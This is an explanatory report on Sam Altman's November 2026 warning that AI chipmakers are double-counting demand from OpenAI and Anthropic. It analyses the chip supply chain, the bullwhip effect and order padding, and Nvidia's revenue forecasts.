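# Sam Altman's November 2026 warning of an AI chip glut

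## What Altman said, and to whom

On 16 November 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said in a public interview that many makers of artificial intelligence chips expect to sell most of their output to the same few customers, including OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. He said OpenAI will not buy everything that each of them makes. Sixteen days earlier, at a closed meeting with Samsung executives in South Korea, he had called this double counting and spoken of short-term ups and downs. On both occasions he also expressed confidence in the underlying demand. A chip glut means that companies make more chips than buyers will take at a price that covers the cost of making them. Whether Altman predicted one depends on the interpretation of a few sentences, most of which reached the public in translation.

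### Who orders from whom

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Its speed depends on how quickly memory can supply it with data, and two kinds of memory chip matter here. DRAM is the ordinary working memory in laptops, phones and servers. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is DRAM stacked in layers and packaged right beside the AI chip so that far more data can reach the processor at once.

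| Kind of company | What it does | Whom it orders from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Trains models and sells their use | Cloud companies, and more and more often chip designers directly | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Cloud company | Runs data centres and rents out computing | Chip designers | Hyperscalers (the largest, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and neoclouds (newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that often borrow to buy chips) |
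| Chip designer | Designs AI chips and sells them | Foundries and memory makers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
| Foundry | Manufactures chips that others design | Equipment makers such as ASML | TSMC, Samsung |
| Memory maker | Makes DRAM and HBM | Equipment makers | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron |

A single order passes through several companies. OpenAI works out how much computing it will need over the next few years, and a cloud company agrees to provide it and buys processors from a company such as Nvidia. Nvidia then books high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a memory maker and wafers, the silicon discs on which many chips are made at once, from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC mostly sees Nvidia's forecast, which is several steps removed from OpenAI's plan, and has to act on it early because a new chip factory takes years to build.

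Companies often span more than one row. Samsung makes memory and also runs a foundry, while Google designs chips, rents out computing and trains its own models. OpenAI has begun to span rows too. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about OpenAI's and Anthropic's chip plans, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled a processor called Jalapeño in the summer of 2026 for running finished models, a job known as inference. OpenAI plans a small deployment by the end of the year and larger ones between 2027 and 2029, alongside the chips it gets from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, a maker of unusually large processors. Anthropic's models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Between them, the two companies are customers for at least six families of AI chip, whereas a few years ago Nvidia's was the only one that mattered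 much.

### The Semafor interview

Reed Albergotti, a journalist at the news organisation Semafor, interviewed Altman at Semafor's Silicon Valley and the World event in Menlo Park, California. The event page, *Silicon Valley & The World*, lists the dates as 17 and 18 November, but the interview took place on Monday the 16th. Constantin (2026) published an account of it, *‘Heroes have flaws’*, online that evening.

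Altman was describing the industry's planning errors at an event whose co-chairs and advisers include people who run that industry, which affects how to interpret his remark. Semafor lists him as one of six co-chairs. Among the others are Lisa Su of AMD, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang, who had by then resigned from Nvidia. The advisory board includes Jay Y. Lee of Samsung, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave and Christophe Fouquet of ASML. Between them, these people cover every row of the table above.

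By that date the Samsung remarks were in the newspapers, and as Constantin reports, Altman used the interview to explain them. The fullest version of his answer is in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a short Chinese-language item from a financial news service. Altman first agreed ("that's right"), then said that for a long time the industry had in effect one supplier of AI chips. Anyone estimating wafer demand could ask a company like OpenAI what it expected to need and treat the reply as a fair guide to how many chips would sell. Altman did not name the supplier. 박 (2026), in *샘 올트먼 "젠슨 황은 내 영웅…영웅도 결점은 있어*, a Korean report with nearly the same account of this passage, identifies it as Nvidia, which has since faced competition from AMD, Google and Cerebras.

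"There are now many people making chips," Altman went on, in the English wording that *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) quotes at length. He said many of them expect OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other buyers to take "most of the volume". He contrasted this with "some limited amount of demand and data centers, and everything else". A processor needs a building, a power supply and cooling before it can be used, which limits how many chips OpenAI can take in a given year, however many it wants.

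Altman then said that the chipmakers are all "talking to the silicon supply chain", each on the assumption that OpenAI will buy its whole output. These over-optimistic sales plans could affect suppliers as well as the chipmakers, because once several chipmakers book wafers and memory based on them, foundries and memory makers may prepare to meet the same demand from OpenAI more than once.

Altman ended on a reassuring note, saying in 格隆汇's version that overall demand and data-centre construction were fundamentally solid, but that OpenAI neither could nor needed to take every supplier's full capacity.

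Altman gave no figures, and he did not say how large the overlap was, which suppliers it affected most or when it would become apparent. Duprey writes that Altman's concern was timing, and that supply and demand might not match over shorter periods. That is a reasonable reading, but Altman mentions no period in the words Duprey quotes, and the reference to the short term comes from Korea.

### The meeting in Yongin

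On 31 October, Altman met about fifty heads of Samsung companies in electronics, finance and biotechnology at the group's training centre in Yongin, south of Seoul. Samsung described the visit as an AI seminar for executives. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, published on 6 November, reports that Samsung's chip chief attended and that Altman then had lunch with Chey Tae-won, whose SK group controls the memory maker SK hynix. No new memory deal followed.

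Altman was speaking to Samsung, a supplier that did business, or hoped to, with both of the companies he was about to name, OpenAI and Anthropic. Samsung and SK hynix had agreed in October 2025 to work towards supplying memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Samsung's foundry had also talked with OpenAI about making a custom chip, but those talks had stalled by early June 2026, according to 虎嗅网. By then Anthropic was discussing a chip of its own with the same foundry, and Samsung had invested in Anthropic's funding round in May.

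What he told them stayed private until 11 November, when the Korean daily Financial News published extracts from a record of the questions and answers. The article is by 임 and 김 (2026), in *[단독]샘 올트먼 "AI 수요 중복 계산, 단기적 기복 있어"..삼성 사장단에 변동성 경고*, and its headline reports that Altman warned Samsung's presidents of volatility. The quotations are in Korean, so the meaning of his remarks is more certain than the exact wording.

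Someone asked Altman whether demand for AI, memory and data centres might saturate or slow down over the next five to ten years. He replied that there are ups and downs in the short term. He mentioned the debate at the time about a neocloud bubble and said demand had been double counted. He then said that only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, really drive the large increases in demand, so supply shocks and an anxious period could follow. This was a stronger claim than anything he later said at Semafor.

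Economists mostly use "supply shock" for a sudden loss of supply, such as an oil embargo, so it is an odd term for the danger Altman seems to have had in mind. When an industry depends on two customers, the obvious risk is that one of them cuts back its plans and suppliers are left with unsold stock. A sudden surplus can also count as a supply shock, and that reading fits the talk of double counting better. But a few minutes later Altman named a shortage of supply as the industry's main constraint, so it is unclear from the Korean text whether he meant a shortage or a surplus.

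It is also unclear who was counting twice. 임 and 김 take Altman to mean that the same construction project appears in several published totals, which does happen with AI infrastructure announcements. But this is the reporters' interpretation, and Altman doesn't mention announcements in the quoted answer. His reference to the neoclouds suggests he may have meant that two cloud companies each order chips for the same OpenAI workload. At Semafor, he attributed the error to the chip designers. These accounts are compatible, since one customer's demand can be overcounted at more than one point in the supply chain. Where they differ, the Semafor version is preferable because in it Altman explains himself in his own words.

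Altman had no doubts about long-run demand for AI. He told the Samsung presidents that it would grow enormously as models came to write custom software on the spot and were used in robots, spacecraft and scientific research. As evidence, he compared usage in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The heaviest user in early 2020 used about 100,000 tokens a month, and the heaviest user at the start of 2026 used 100 billion, a millionfold rise in six years, or roughly a factor of ten every year.

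The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it follows only the most extreme user and leaves out total use. It also starts from a time when there was little market, since OpenAI opened its models to outside developers only in June 2020. Better hardware and software get more tokens out of each processor every year, so the need for processors grows more slowly than the need for tokens. The figures do support Altman's narrower point that one person can use a surprisingly large amount of computing.

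Asked about the biggest bottleneck, Altman listed the supply chain, financing, AI safety together with public acceptance, and the time businesses take to adapt. He said the chip supply chain and data centre infrastructure would be the tightest limits for the next few years, and that the supply chain needed more investment. 임 and 김 remark that it was strange for a customer to urge Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, to spend more while casting doubt on the orders that would justify the spending. Both positions can be right, because a factory started today will produce chips years from now, when Altman expects a shortage, even if next year's forecasts are too high. That offers little reassurance to a Samsung executive who has to approve a budget now.

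### What the headlines made of it

The word "glut" does not appear in Semafor's English quotation, the fuller Chinese translation or the answers that Financial News printed. Altman came closest when he spoke of supply shocks and an anxious period. His argument does include one part of a glut, since if several suppliers plan to sell the same chips to the same buyer, their combined plans exceed what the buyer will take. But a glut would also require the suppliers to make those chips and find no one else to buy them at a decent price, and Altman did not claim that this would happen.

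Some headlines stayed close to what Altman said. 格隆汇 reported in its headline that chipmakers are overestimating OpenAI's demand, as he had said. Amprazis (2026), in *Sam Altman*, told Greek readers that manufacturers count AI chip demand twice, and noted that Samsung had responded to talk of a bubble that same day.

About an hour after its first article, Financial News went further with a second by 박 and 임 (2026), in *[단독] 'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발" [오픈AI, 삼성에 러브콜]*, whose headline presents Altman as conceding the theory of a short-term AI bubble. He had mentioned a dispute about a bubble in one part of the market, the neoclouds, and had conceded that people had counted some demand twice. The headline also includes his forecast of exploding long-term demand, which makes it more balanced than most. Duprey's title also went further, presenting the interview as a warning to investors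 who are betting on endless AI growth, though Altman himself is betting on long-run growth.

*More Bad News for NVIDIA. With Board Planning to Boot Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) gives the boldest reading of the Samsung remarks, calling them a "master plan" to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The remarks partly support this. When the Samsung presidents asked about the pressure to turn a profit, Altman said that OpenAI could get ahead by owning vertically integrated infrastructure cheaper than anyone else's and selling tokens in vast numbers at a low margin. That infrastructure includes chips of OpenAI's own design, but Phillips's summary concludes only that OpenAI would pay Nvidia less over time. *OpenAI’s Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that in February, after reports that OpenAI was unhappy with the speed of Nvidia's hardware, Altman wrote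 on X that he hoped to be "a gigantic customer for a very long time". OpenAI could remain a very large customer without buying everything Nvidia offers.

At Semafor, Altman was clearly talking about AI chips rather than memory. The people "making chips" who talk to the silicon supply chain are the designers and sellers of processors, and memory makers are part of that supply chain. His warning also has implications for memory, since unsold AI chips contain HBM that wasn't needed. His meaning at Yongin is less clear, because the question covered AI, memory and data centres together and he answered about demand in general. 임 and 김 opened their article by saying that Altman had warned of swings in demand for AI memory, a natural angle for a Korean newspaper writing about Samsung, but narrower than what they quote him as saying.

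Altman's remarks about DRAM are a further reason not to read "double counting" as a forecast of unsold memory. In late October, within days of the Yongin meeting, he described the supply of DRAM as limited, in a way that seemed to put data centres ahead of people who want memory for their own machines. The remark was badly received. He then retreated, insisting that everyone should be able to get plenty of RAM for a computer of their own, as GamesRadar+ reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy*. RAM came up again in the Semafor interview. He took back his view about who should get memory first, but not his claim that supply was limited. So around the time he was telling Samsung about double counting, he regarded ordinary memory as scarce, and the press was treating his trip to Korea as a hunt for more of it.

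### Altman as a witness

Altman can speak with authority about what OpenAI plans to buy, including whether it will take the whole output of each supplier. He knows much less about other companies' demand. His claim that two companies drive the growth in demand depends partly on Anthropic's orders, which he does not see. He also does not see what Google or Meta will need for their own products. He may have meant that much of what the cloud companies buy is ultimately for OpenAI and Anthropic. That is plausible, but he did not say so in the published extracts and offered nothing to support it.

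Altman probably knows more than an ordinary customer would about the designers' conversations with foundries, because OpenAI is one of the newcomers he was complaining about. Its Jalapeño chip needs wafers and memory like any other AI chip, and each one installed in a data centre does work that an Nvidia or AMD processor might have done. If Nvidia and AMD have not allowed for this in their forecasts, Altman knows of at least one case of double counting, because OpenAI caused it.

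Altman is a very large buyer of chips, so more factories and lower prices would suit him, and he has been asking for factories for some time. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* (October 2025) opens by describing a run of deals with partners from Nvidia to Samsung. When the interviewer asked about finding an alternative to TSMC, Altman answered, "I would like TSMC to just build more capacity," a line that Fudzilla's *Don't trust Intel yet* (2025) also quoted. The plan he laid out in Yongin, to sell tokens at a thin margin, works only if chips and memory are cheap. If a supplier builds too much, it takes the loss while OpenAI gets a discount. His call for more investment in the supply chain is therefore poor evidence that the investment would pay.

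Self-interest explains the double-counting remark less well. Someone who wants factories built does not normally tell the companies building them that some of their orders may not be real. The remark might make Samsung more cautious, which would mean less memory and higher prices for OpenAI later. Altman could still have had a bargaining motive. A buyer with several sources of chips gains by reminding each supplier that he could do without it, and buyers often open price negotiations by saying they won't buy everything a supplier makes. On this reading, the remark was aimed at this year's prices and the call for investment at prices in 2030. That is possible, but rather elaborate for an answer to a general question about the next decade.

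Altman's talk of solid demand also counts against the charge that he was simply trying to talk prices down. Suppliers who hear that their largest customers will be short of chips for years have good reason to hold firm on price, so a buyer thinking only of the next contract would have kept quiet about it. But the reassurance also helps him with investors and lenders. He said at Semafor that OpenAI would go public at some point, and to sell shares it needs investors to believe in its market. It also needs lenders to believe in its data centres, including one in Ohio with a guarantee from Nvidia that Albergotti put at roughly $105 billion. When Albergotti asked whether such guarantees still carried the same weight, Altman had little choice but to say yes. Constantin reports him as replying that people still trusted them and that revenues and demand were growing strongly enough for the industry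 to be fine.

Altman's optimism seems to be his settled view, not a performance for Samsung. Two days before the Yongin meeting, the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) released a long conversation with him, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, in which he explained how robots would help scale up future gigawatt data centres. The industry uses gigawatts, a unit of electric power, as a rough measure of how many AI chips a site can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

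Altman made the same claim about double counting in private and then in public, but this is only mildly reassuring. The private version had leaked by the time he spoke to Albergotti, so he could not easily have dropped the claim. The private version is better evidence of what he thinks, because he gave it to suppliers who could compare it with their own order books, and he apparently did not expect a newspaper to print it.

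## How double-counted demand can produce a glut

The phrase "double counting" covers three different situations in the chip business, and they carry very different risks of a glut.

### Forecasts, orders and announcements

Forecasts overlap when rival suppliers each expect a large share of one buyer's purchases and the shares add up to more than the whole. This can happen even if no one has placed an order and every forecast is reasonable. If three companies bid for one contract, each may have a fair chance of winning it and has to be ready to deliver all of it, so together they prepare for three contracts.

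A cloud company that fears a shortage orders the same chips from two suppliers, takes whichever delivery comes first and cancels the other order. Until it cancels, both suppliers have an order from a real customer, and neither can see the duplicate.

Repeated announcements can inflate public totals of demand. An AI company announces a data centre, the cloud company that will run it adds the contract to its backlog, and the chip designer adds the processors to its expected sales. Each company's total may be correct, but adding the three together overstates the size of the market. This can mislead investors, but it produces extra chips only if a manufacturer plans its factories from such a sum.

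Two suppliers can also share a customer without any double counting. Duprey lists four companies that sell to the same AI labs: Nvidia, AMD, the memory maker Micron, and Coherent, which makes optical components. Nvidia and AMD compete for the same space in a data centre, so a gigawatt that one wins is mostly lost to the other. Memory and optical parts are needed whichever one wins. Demand for Micron's and Coherent's parts is double-counted indirectly, when two chip designers both order them for the same gigawatt.

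Altman's answer at Semafor is consistent with overlapping forecasts. His vaguer answer in Yongin could also describe duplicate orders, although the published extracts don't mention cancellations. 임 and 김 interpret the Yongin answer as referring to repeated announcements, but they don't name a project. Overlapping forecasts are hard for outsiders to detect because suppliers rarely publish their plans for each customer.

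### An invented year of chip sales

Suppose two AI companies together need 20 gigawatts of new chips in a year, and nobody else buys any. Four suppliers plan to sell them 12, 6, 5 and 4 gigawatts, a total of 27. The outcome depends on how many chips the foundries and memory makers can support.

| Gigawatts of chips | Year 1, supply is tight | Year 1, supply matches the plans | Year 2, same capacity, need up 35% |
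|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| Capacity of foundries and memory makers | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| Result | 2 short | 7 too many | In balance |

With capacity for 18 gigawatts, every chip sells and the AI companies still don't get enough. Together, the suppliers sell 9 gigawatts less than they planned. If the largest booked its wafers early and gets all 12 gigawatts it planned for, the other three share the remaining 6, though they planned for 15. Yet all four can truthfully report that they sold everything they could make. Selling out during a shortage is therefore no evidence against double counting, because the overlap doesn't affect sales until the bottleneck eases.

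With capacity for 27 gigawatts, the same plans leave 7 gigawatts unused, or 35% of what the buyers need. Only the decisions of the foundries and memory makers differ between the two cases. If need then grows by 35%, to 27 gigawatts, the buyers can use all the capacity that looked excessive a year earlier. If it grows by 50%, to 30 gigawatts, they will be 3 gigawatts short again. Altman can therefore expect trouble in the short term and scarcity in the long term without contradicting himself.

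The example makes the recovery look slightly easier than it would be, because it treats spare capacity and unsold chips as the same thing. If the suppliers notice the problem early and make only 20 gigawatts of chips, the factories are partly idle for a year, and then growing need uses the spare capacity. If they make all 27, they start the second year with 7 gigawatts of unsold chips and the capacity to make 27 more. Need would have to grow by 70% to absorb all 34 gigawatts, or the old chips would have to sell at a discount to newer ones.

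Growing use of AI doesn't guarantee growing chip sales either. A chip works for several years, so each year AI companies buy roughly what they need to expand and to replace old chips. Suppose they have 40 gigawatts running and buy 20 more, which brings them to 60. If their computing grows by 30% the following year, they need another 18. Chip sales have then fallen by a tenth, and factories built to supply 27 gigawatts a year have a third of their capacity to spare. Altman's figures on token use therefore aren't enough to show whether suppliers are building too much, because that depends more on how fast computing is expanding than on whether it is.

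Lead time, the delay between deciding to add supply and having the chips, makes these mistakes larger. Suppose suppliers expect need to grow by 35% a year from 20 gigawatts, but it grows by 15%. If they plan capacity one year ahead, they will have 27 gigawatts against a need of 23, an excess of about 17%. If they plan three years ahead, they will have about 49 gigawatts against a need of 30, an excess of 62%. The error in the annual growth rate is the same in both cases, but with the longer lead time suppliers have to commit to three years of growth before they can discover it.

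### Why orders swing more than demand

Economists and operations researchers have for decades studied a related problem called the bullwhip effect, in which a company's orders to its supplier vary more than its own sales, and the swings grow at each step up the supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gave the standard account. Procter & Gamble saw the effect in nappies, where distributors' orders varied more than parents' purchases could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers swung more than customer demand, and orders to the company's chip division swung more still. The paper also repeats a common claim that the DRAM market is far more volatile than the computer market.

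Lee and colleagues start with a shop that has no bullwhip effect. The shop doesn't use past sales to forecast, its supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing extra, and prices never change. Each period, the shop orders what it sold in the last one, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Lee and colleagues then drop the four conditions one at a time, and each change alone produces a bullwhip effect.

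The first change lets the shop forecast from its sales. In Lee and colleagues' model, demand in each period depends partly on demand in the period before, through a correlation between 0 and 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and sales jump from 100 to 120. The shop replaces the 120 it sold and also raises its target stock, because higher sales now suggest higher sales next time. With no lead time it orders 130. With a very long lead time it orders close to 140, since it has to cover many future periods in which sales may stay high. The supplier's orders therefore rise by 30 to almost 40, although customers bought only 20 more. If the supplier then forecasts from those orders, it exaggerates the increase again. Lee and colleagues call this "double forecasting". The term sounds like Altman's complaint, but it describes successive companies in one supply chain, and he was talking about rivals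 at the same level of the chain.

When a company batches its orders, placing them every few weeks instead of continuously, its supplier gets a burst of orders and then none. The swings are larger when many customers order at the same time. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers who receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. AI data centres probably cause an extreme form of this, because a company fitting out a large site needs most of its processors at about the same time.

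Changing prices also distort orders. A buyer stocks up when the price is low and then stops buying, so the supplier sees a boom followed by a slump even if customers' use was steady. In the model, prices switch at random between two levels, but an expected price rise gives buyers the same incentive. A cloud company that expects memory to cost more next year has a reason to buy next year's memory now.

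Shortage is the remaining cause, and for AI chips it matters most.

### Padding orders in a shortage

Suppose a single supplier has 18 gigawatts of chips to share between two AI companies that need 10 each, and divides them in proportion to their orders. If both order 10, each gets 9. If one orders 12 and the other stays at 10, they get about 9.8 and 8.2. The second company therefore orders 12 as well, and both are back at 9. The supplier now has orders for 24 gigawatts, although the companies need only 20.

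Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, several identical shops place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer can produce. If a shortage were impossible, each shop would order the amount that best balances the cost of unsold stock against the cost of missed sales. When rationing is possible, every shop orders at least that much, and under mild conditions more. Shops limit the excess because output may be ample, in which case they would receive everything they ordered. Generous terms for cancelling or returning goods remove that restraint, and Lee and colleagues list them among the factors that encourage over-ordering. They warn that in a shortage, order data may have "little or even negative" value to a manufacturer planning its capacity.

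In 1999, Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere showed that buyers have a reason to exaggerate their orders under a broad class of rationing rules, including proportional sharing. They also described rules under which buyers do best by ordering honestly. Lee and colleagues recommend a simple rule that General Motors used with its dealers, which is to allocate scarce goods by past sales so that a larger order doesn't bring a larger share. This rule is harder to apply to AI chips, because a newcomer has little sales history and one established buyer may be growing several times faster than another.

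The chip industry has seen padded orders before. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) describes a 1995 microprocessor shortage in which Intel and AMD had to ration their output among computer makers such as Dell, Compaq and HP, which placed multiple orders to improve their chances of getting chips. Drawing on Cachon and Lariviere, Goncalves adds that shortages are common where capacity is expensive and slow to acquire, which is true of chip factories.

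Prompted by a large write-off at the network equipment maker Cisco, Armony and Plambeck (2005) modeled how duplicate orders affect a manufacturer's plans in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*. In their model, a manufacturer sells through two distributors. When both are out of stock, a customer orders from both, then cancels one order when the other arrives. A manufacturer who doesn't know about the duplicates overestimates both demand and how readily customers cancel. These errors can lead her to build too little capacity in the short term, but in the long run, if demand is stable, she builds too much. Duplicate orders can therefore exist alongside a real shortage for some time, so the shortage doesn't prove that the orders reflect real demand.

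In the AI business, rationing can also turn overlapping forecasts into overlapping orders, because chip designers have to buy wafers and memory. A designer that books too few wafers may win an OpenAI contract it cannot fulfil, so it makes sense to book enough before winning the contract. Its rivals do the same. Even if every designer knows that the industry's plans add up to more than OpenAI needs, each may still have no reason to cut its own.

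### How large the swings can be

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, put a lower limit on the effect of forecasting and lead times. Variance measures how widely a quantity moves around its average. If D is customer demand and q is the order the shop sends to its manufacturer, then

Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

where p is the number of past periods in the forecast and L stands for the lead time. With L = 4 and p = 8, the terms are 1, 1 and 0.5, so orders have at least 2.5 times the variance of demand. In everyday units the difference is smaller. The typical swing is the square root of the variance, and it grows by about 58%.

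*Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a lecture by Simchi-Levi, one of the researchers, defines L as the lead time plus one, because the shop must also cover the period in which it orders. L = 4 therefore means a delay of three periods. If the delay is four periods, L is 5 and the bound rises to about 3.

The result holds for one shop and one manufacturer. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, sets out the other assumptions. The shop's forecast is the plain average of its sales over the last p periods. In every period it orders enough to bring its stock up to a target based on that forecast, and it can return any excess free of charge. Demand in each period is independent of demand in the others. The bound is exact when the shop keeps no safety stock, and in simulations of other cases the true figure was close to the bound. Chen and colleagues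 report that free returns, the least realistic assumption, made little difference in their simulations.

When demand has correlation ρ over time, the last two terms are multiplied by 1 − ρᵖ. With ρ = 0.9 and p = 8, the bound falls from 2.5 to about 1.85. In the model of Lee and colleagues, correlation instead increases amplification, and there is none without it. The results differ because the shops forecast differently. Lee's shop knows the true pattern of demand and reacts only when a change in sales helps predict future demand, while Chen's shop uses a rule of thumb and also reacts to noise. The lead time alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the bullwhip effect. In *When bullwhip increases in the lead time*, Gaalman, Disney and Wang even examine separately for each pattern of demand whether a longer lead time increases or reduces the effect.

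An AI chip passes through several companies, and the effect can multiply at each step. If three companies in a row each have L = 4 and p = 8, and each forecasts only from the orders it receives, the variance at the far end is at least 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 15.6 times that of final demand. Simchi-Levi gives a second formula for a chain in which every company sees the final customer's demand. That formula adds the lead times together and gives 8.5 for the same three companies, so sharing the information roughly halves the distortion but doesn't remove it.

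When there was a single AI chip supplier, as Altman recalled at Semafor, the market resembled that second chain. With several suppliers, OpenAI's estimate of its needs gives each of them the size of the market but not its own share. Sharing data on final demand, the usual remedy for the bullwhip effect, therefore wouldn't stop their forecasts from overlapping. A chip designer would also need its rivals' plans, which they have good reason to keep secret. A foundry is better placed because it takes orders from competing designers, so it can add up their requests and compare the total with what the AI companies say they need.

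The numbers in the formula are a poor guide to how far AI chip orders will swing, because OpenAI doesn't order by averaging its last eight quarters, its demand has no stable average, and nobody takes back a gigawatt of processors free of charge. As in the formula, though, reacting to recent growth becomes more dangerous as the delay before delivery gets longer.

### Evidence from real supply chains

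There is good evidence that scarcity makes companies hoard, though the effect was modest in the best-measured case. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) followed 3,251 products through a chain of one supplier and 73 stores for 1,370 days. Shipments from suppliers varied more than sales to customers, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. When goods ran short upstream, stores rushed to stockpile at the same time, which raised measures of the effect by 6% to 19%. An AI company could be much more tempted to hoard than a store, because a missed delivery may put it behind a competitor. But it also risks far more money on stock it may not need, and it needs somewhere to install and power the chips.

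Laboratory experiments show that human error also plays some part in amplifying demand. In the "beer game", which the management scholar John Sterman studied in 1989, four players run successive stages of a supply chain and see only their neighbours' orders. They tend to forget about goods they have already ordered and order them again. Lee and colleagues accept that this happens but argue that rational players with so little information would also amplify demand. Croson and Donohue, in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, still found the effect in experiments that controlled for the operational causes. A warning from a customer like Altman may correct suppliers who have simply misjudged demand, but suppliers protecting their place in a queue may agree with him and still keep their bookings.

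Other evidence suggests that many industries don't amplify swings in demand. Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt (2007) looked at American industries one by one and found that wholesalers generally amplified the swings, while retailers and most manufacturers did not. Industries with strongly seasonal sales tended to smooth them, presumably because the peaks were predictable. A factory is cheaper to run at a steady rate, so a manufacturer should build up stock in quiet months and sell it in busy ones, which makes production smoother than sales. However, Lee and colleagues note that early studies of national statistics had found that production varied more than sales.

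Lee's model also allows for orders that are smoother than sales. This happens if a high period tends to precede a low one, because the shop learns not to react. AI demand has instead grown year after year, so in this respect it resembles the cases where orders swing more than sales. Chip factories are expensive to leave idle, so their owners have a strong reason to keep them running at a constant rate. Output may therefore look steady while the orders behind it are badly inflated, and the excess appears first in cancellations, unsold stock or a new factory with too little work.

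### What turns double counting into a glut

Overlapping plans become a glut only if chip manufacturers act on them. A foundry or memory maker that builds for 20 gigawatts when designers ask for 27 will disappoint its customers and may lose some to a competitor, but it won't cause an oversupply. Each manufacturer has to judge how far to discount the requests, and the models include no figure for this.

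Contract terms also affect how much buyers pad their orders. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in the computer business under which a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, can change it by up to 30% four weeks later, and can change the revised figure by up to 15% four weeks after that. A buyer who began at 100 units can end anywhere between about 60 and 150, and the final figure becomes binding ten weeks before delivery. Having to pay for that amount discourages padding, but a glut can still occur if the buyer misjudged its own needs. The buyer or its lenders, rather than the supplier, would then hold the unwanted chips.

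Whether anyone notices the excess capacity depends on timing. In the invented example, one year of 35% growth was enough to absorb it, but slower growth or a longer wait would have left factories idle. If extra capacity arrives while buyers are short of power and buildings, the effect is the same as weak demand, however much computing AI companies want.

A surplus is also a glut only if nobody else will buy it at a price above cost. The example left out other customers, but universities, governments and ordinary businesses would all use more computing if it were cheaper. If a modest price cut sold the 7 gigawatts and still left the suppliers a profit, they would have a disappointing year but not a glut in the strict sense. Suppliers whose chips sell for far more than they cost to make may have a lot of room for such cuts, while a memory maker whose factory has just doubled its costs has less.

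None of the models can show whether these conditions hold at the end of 2026. That depends on how much capacity the foundries and memory makers are adding, how much of it their customers have committed to pay for, and how quickly OpenAI, Anthropic and the others can put chips to use. Suppliers' accounts contain some of these figures.

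## What suppliers' accounts and order books show

On 17 November 2026, the day after Altman's interview with Albergotti, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. These figures show no sign that buyers were holding back, but customers ordered most of those chips earlier, during a shortage, when overlapping plans don't reduce anyone's sales. Suppliers' forecasts and the promises behind them are a better test of Altman's warning.

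### Nvidia's forecasts

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, give or take 3%, in the quarter that ends in January 2027. That would be 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the new quarter is a week longer, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report that translates most of Nvidia's call with analysts. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. The forecast may just be cautious. In August, Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the October quarter, and actual revenue was 7% higher. If Nvidia beats the new forecast by the same percentage, weekly revenue will rise by about 12%.

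In August, Nvidia also gave its first year-ahead forecast, of about 70% revenue growth in its fiscal year 2028 (roughly calendar 2027). The forecast implied $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). On the November call, Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned, raised the growth forecast to 75%. Nvidia is on course for revenue of more than $400 billion this fiscal year, so 75% growth would mean at least $700 billion in the next.

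In FactSet's transcript of the August call, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang says he published the forecast because customers, shareholders and suppliers were all committing a lot of money and he wanted them to work from the same information. This partly solves the problem Altman described, since a parts maker no longer has to guess Nvidia's plans, but the parts maker still can't tell whether AMD is planning to sell to the same data centres.

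Kress said the 70% growth was the most Nvidia's supply would allow. Customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100%, and she expected supply to limit sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Inflated forecasts could account for some of the gap. The 30-percentage-point difference equals at least $120 billion, based on this year's revenue, and no one will know whether customers would have spent that money until Nvidia has enough chips to sell them.

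Nvidia's way of rationing chips should discourage some padding of orders. According to 刘, it charges customers the same prices and gives priority to those with sites and funding ready, so a company gains little by padding an order unless it also has somewhere to put the chips. Kress said the 75% outlook also allows for how ready the data centres are and how much customers can borrow. However, a company with one finished building can still discuss it with both Nvidia and AMD, and each may count it as a likely sale.

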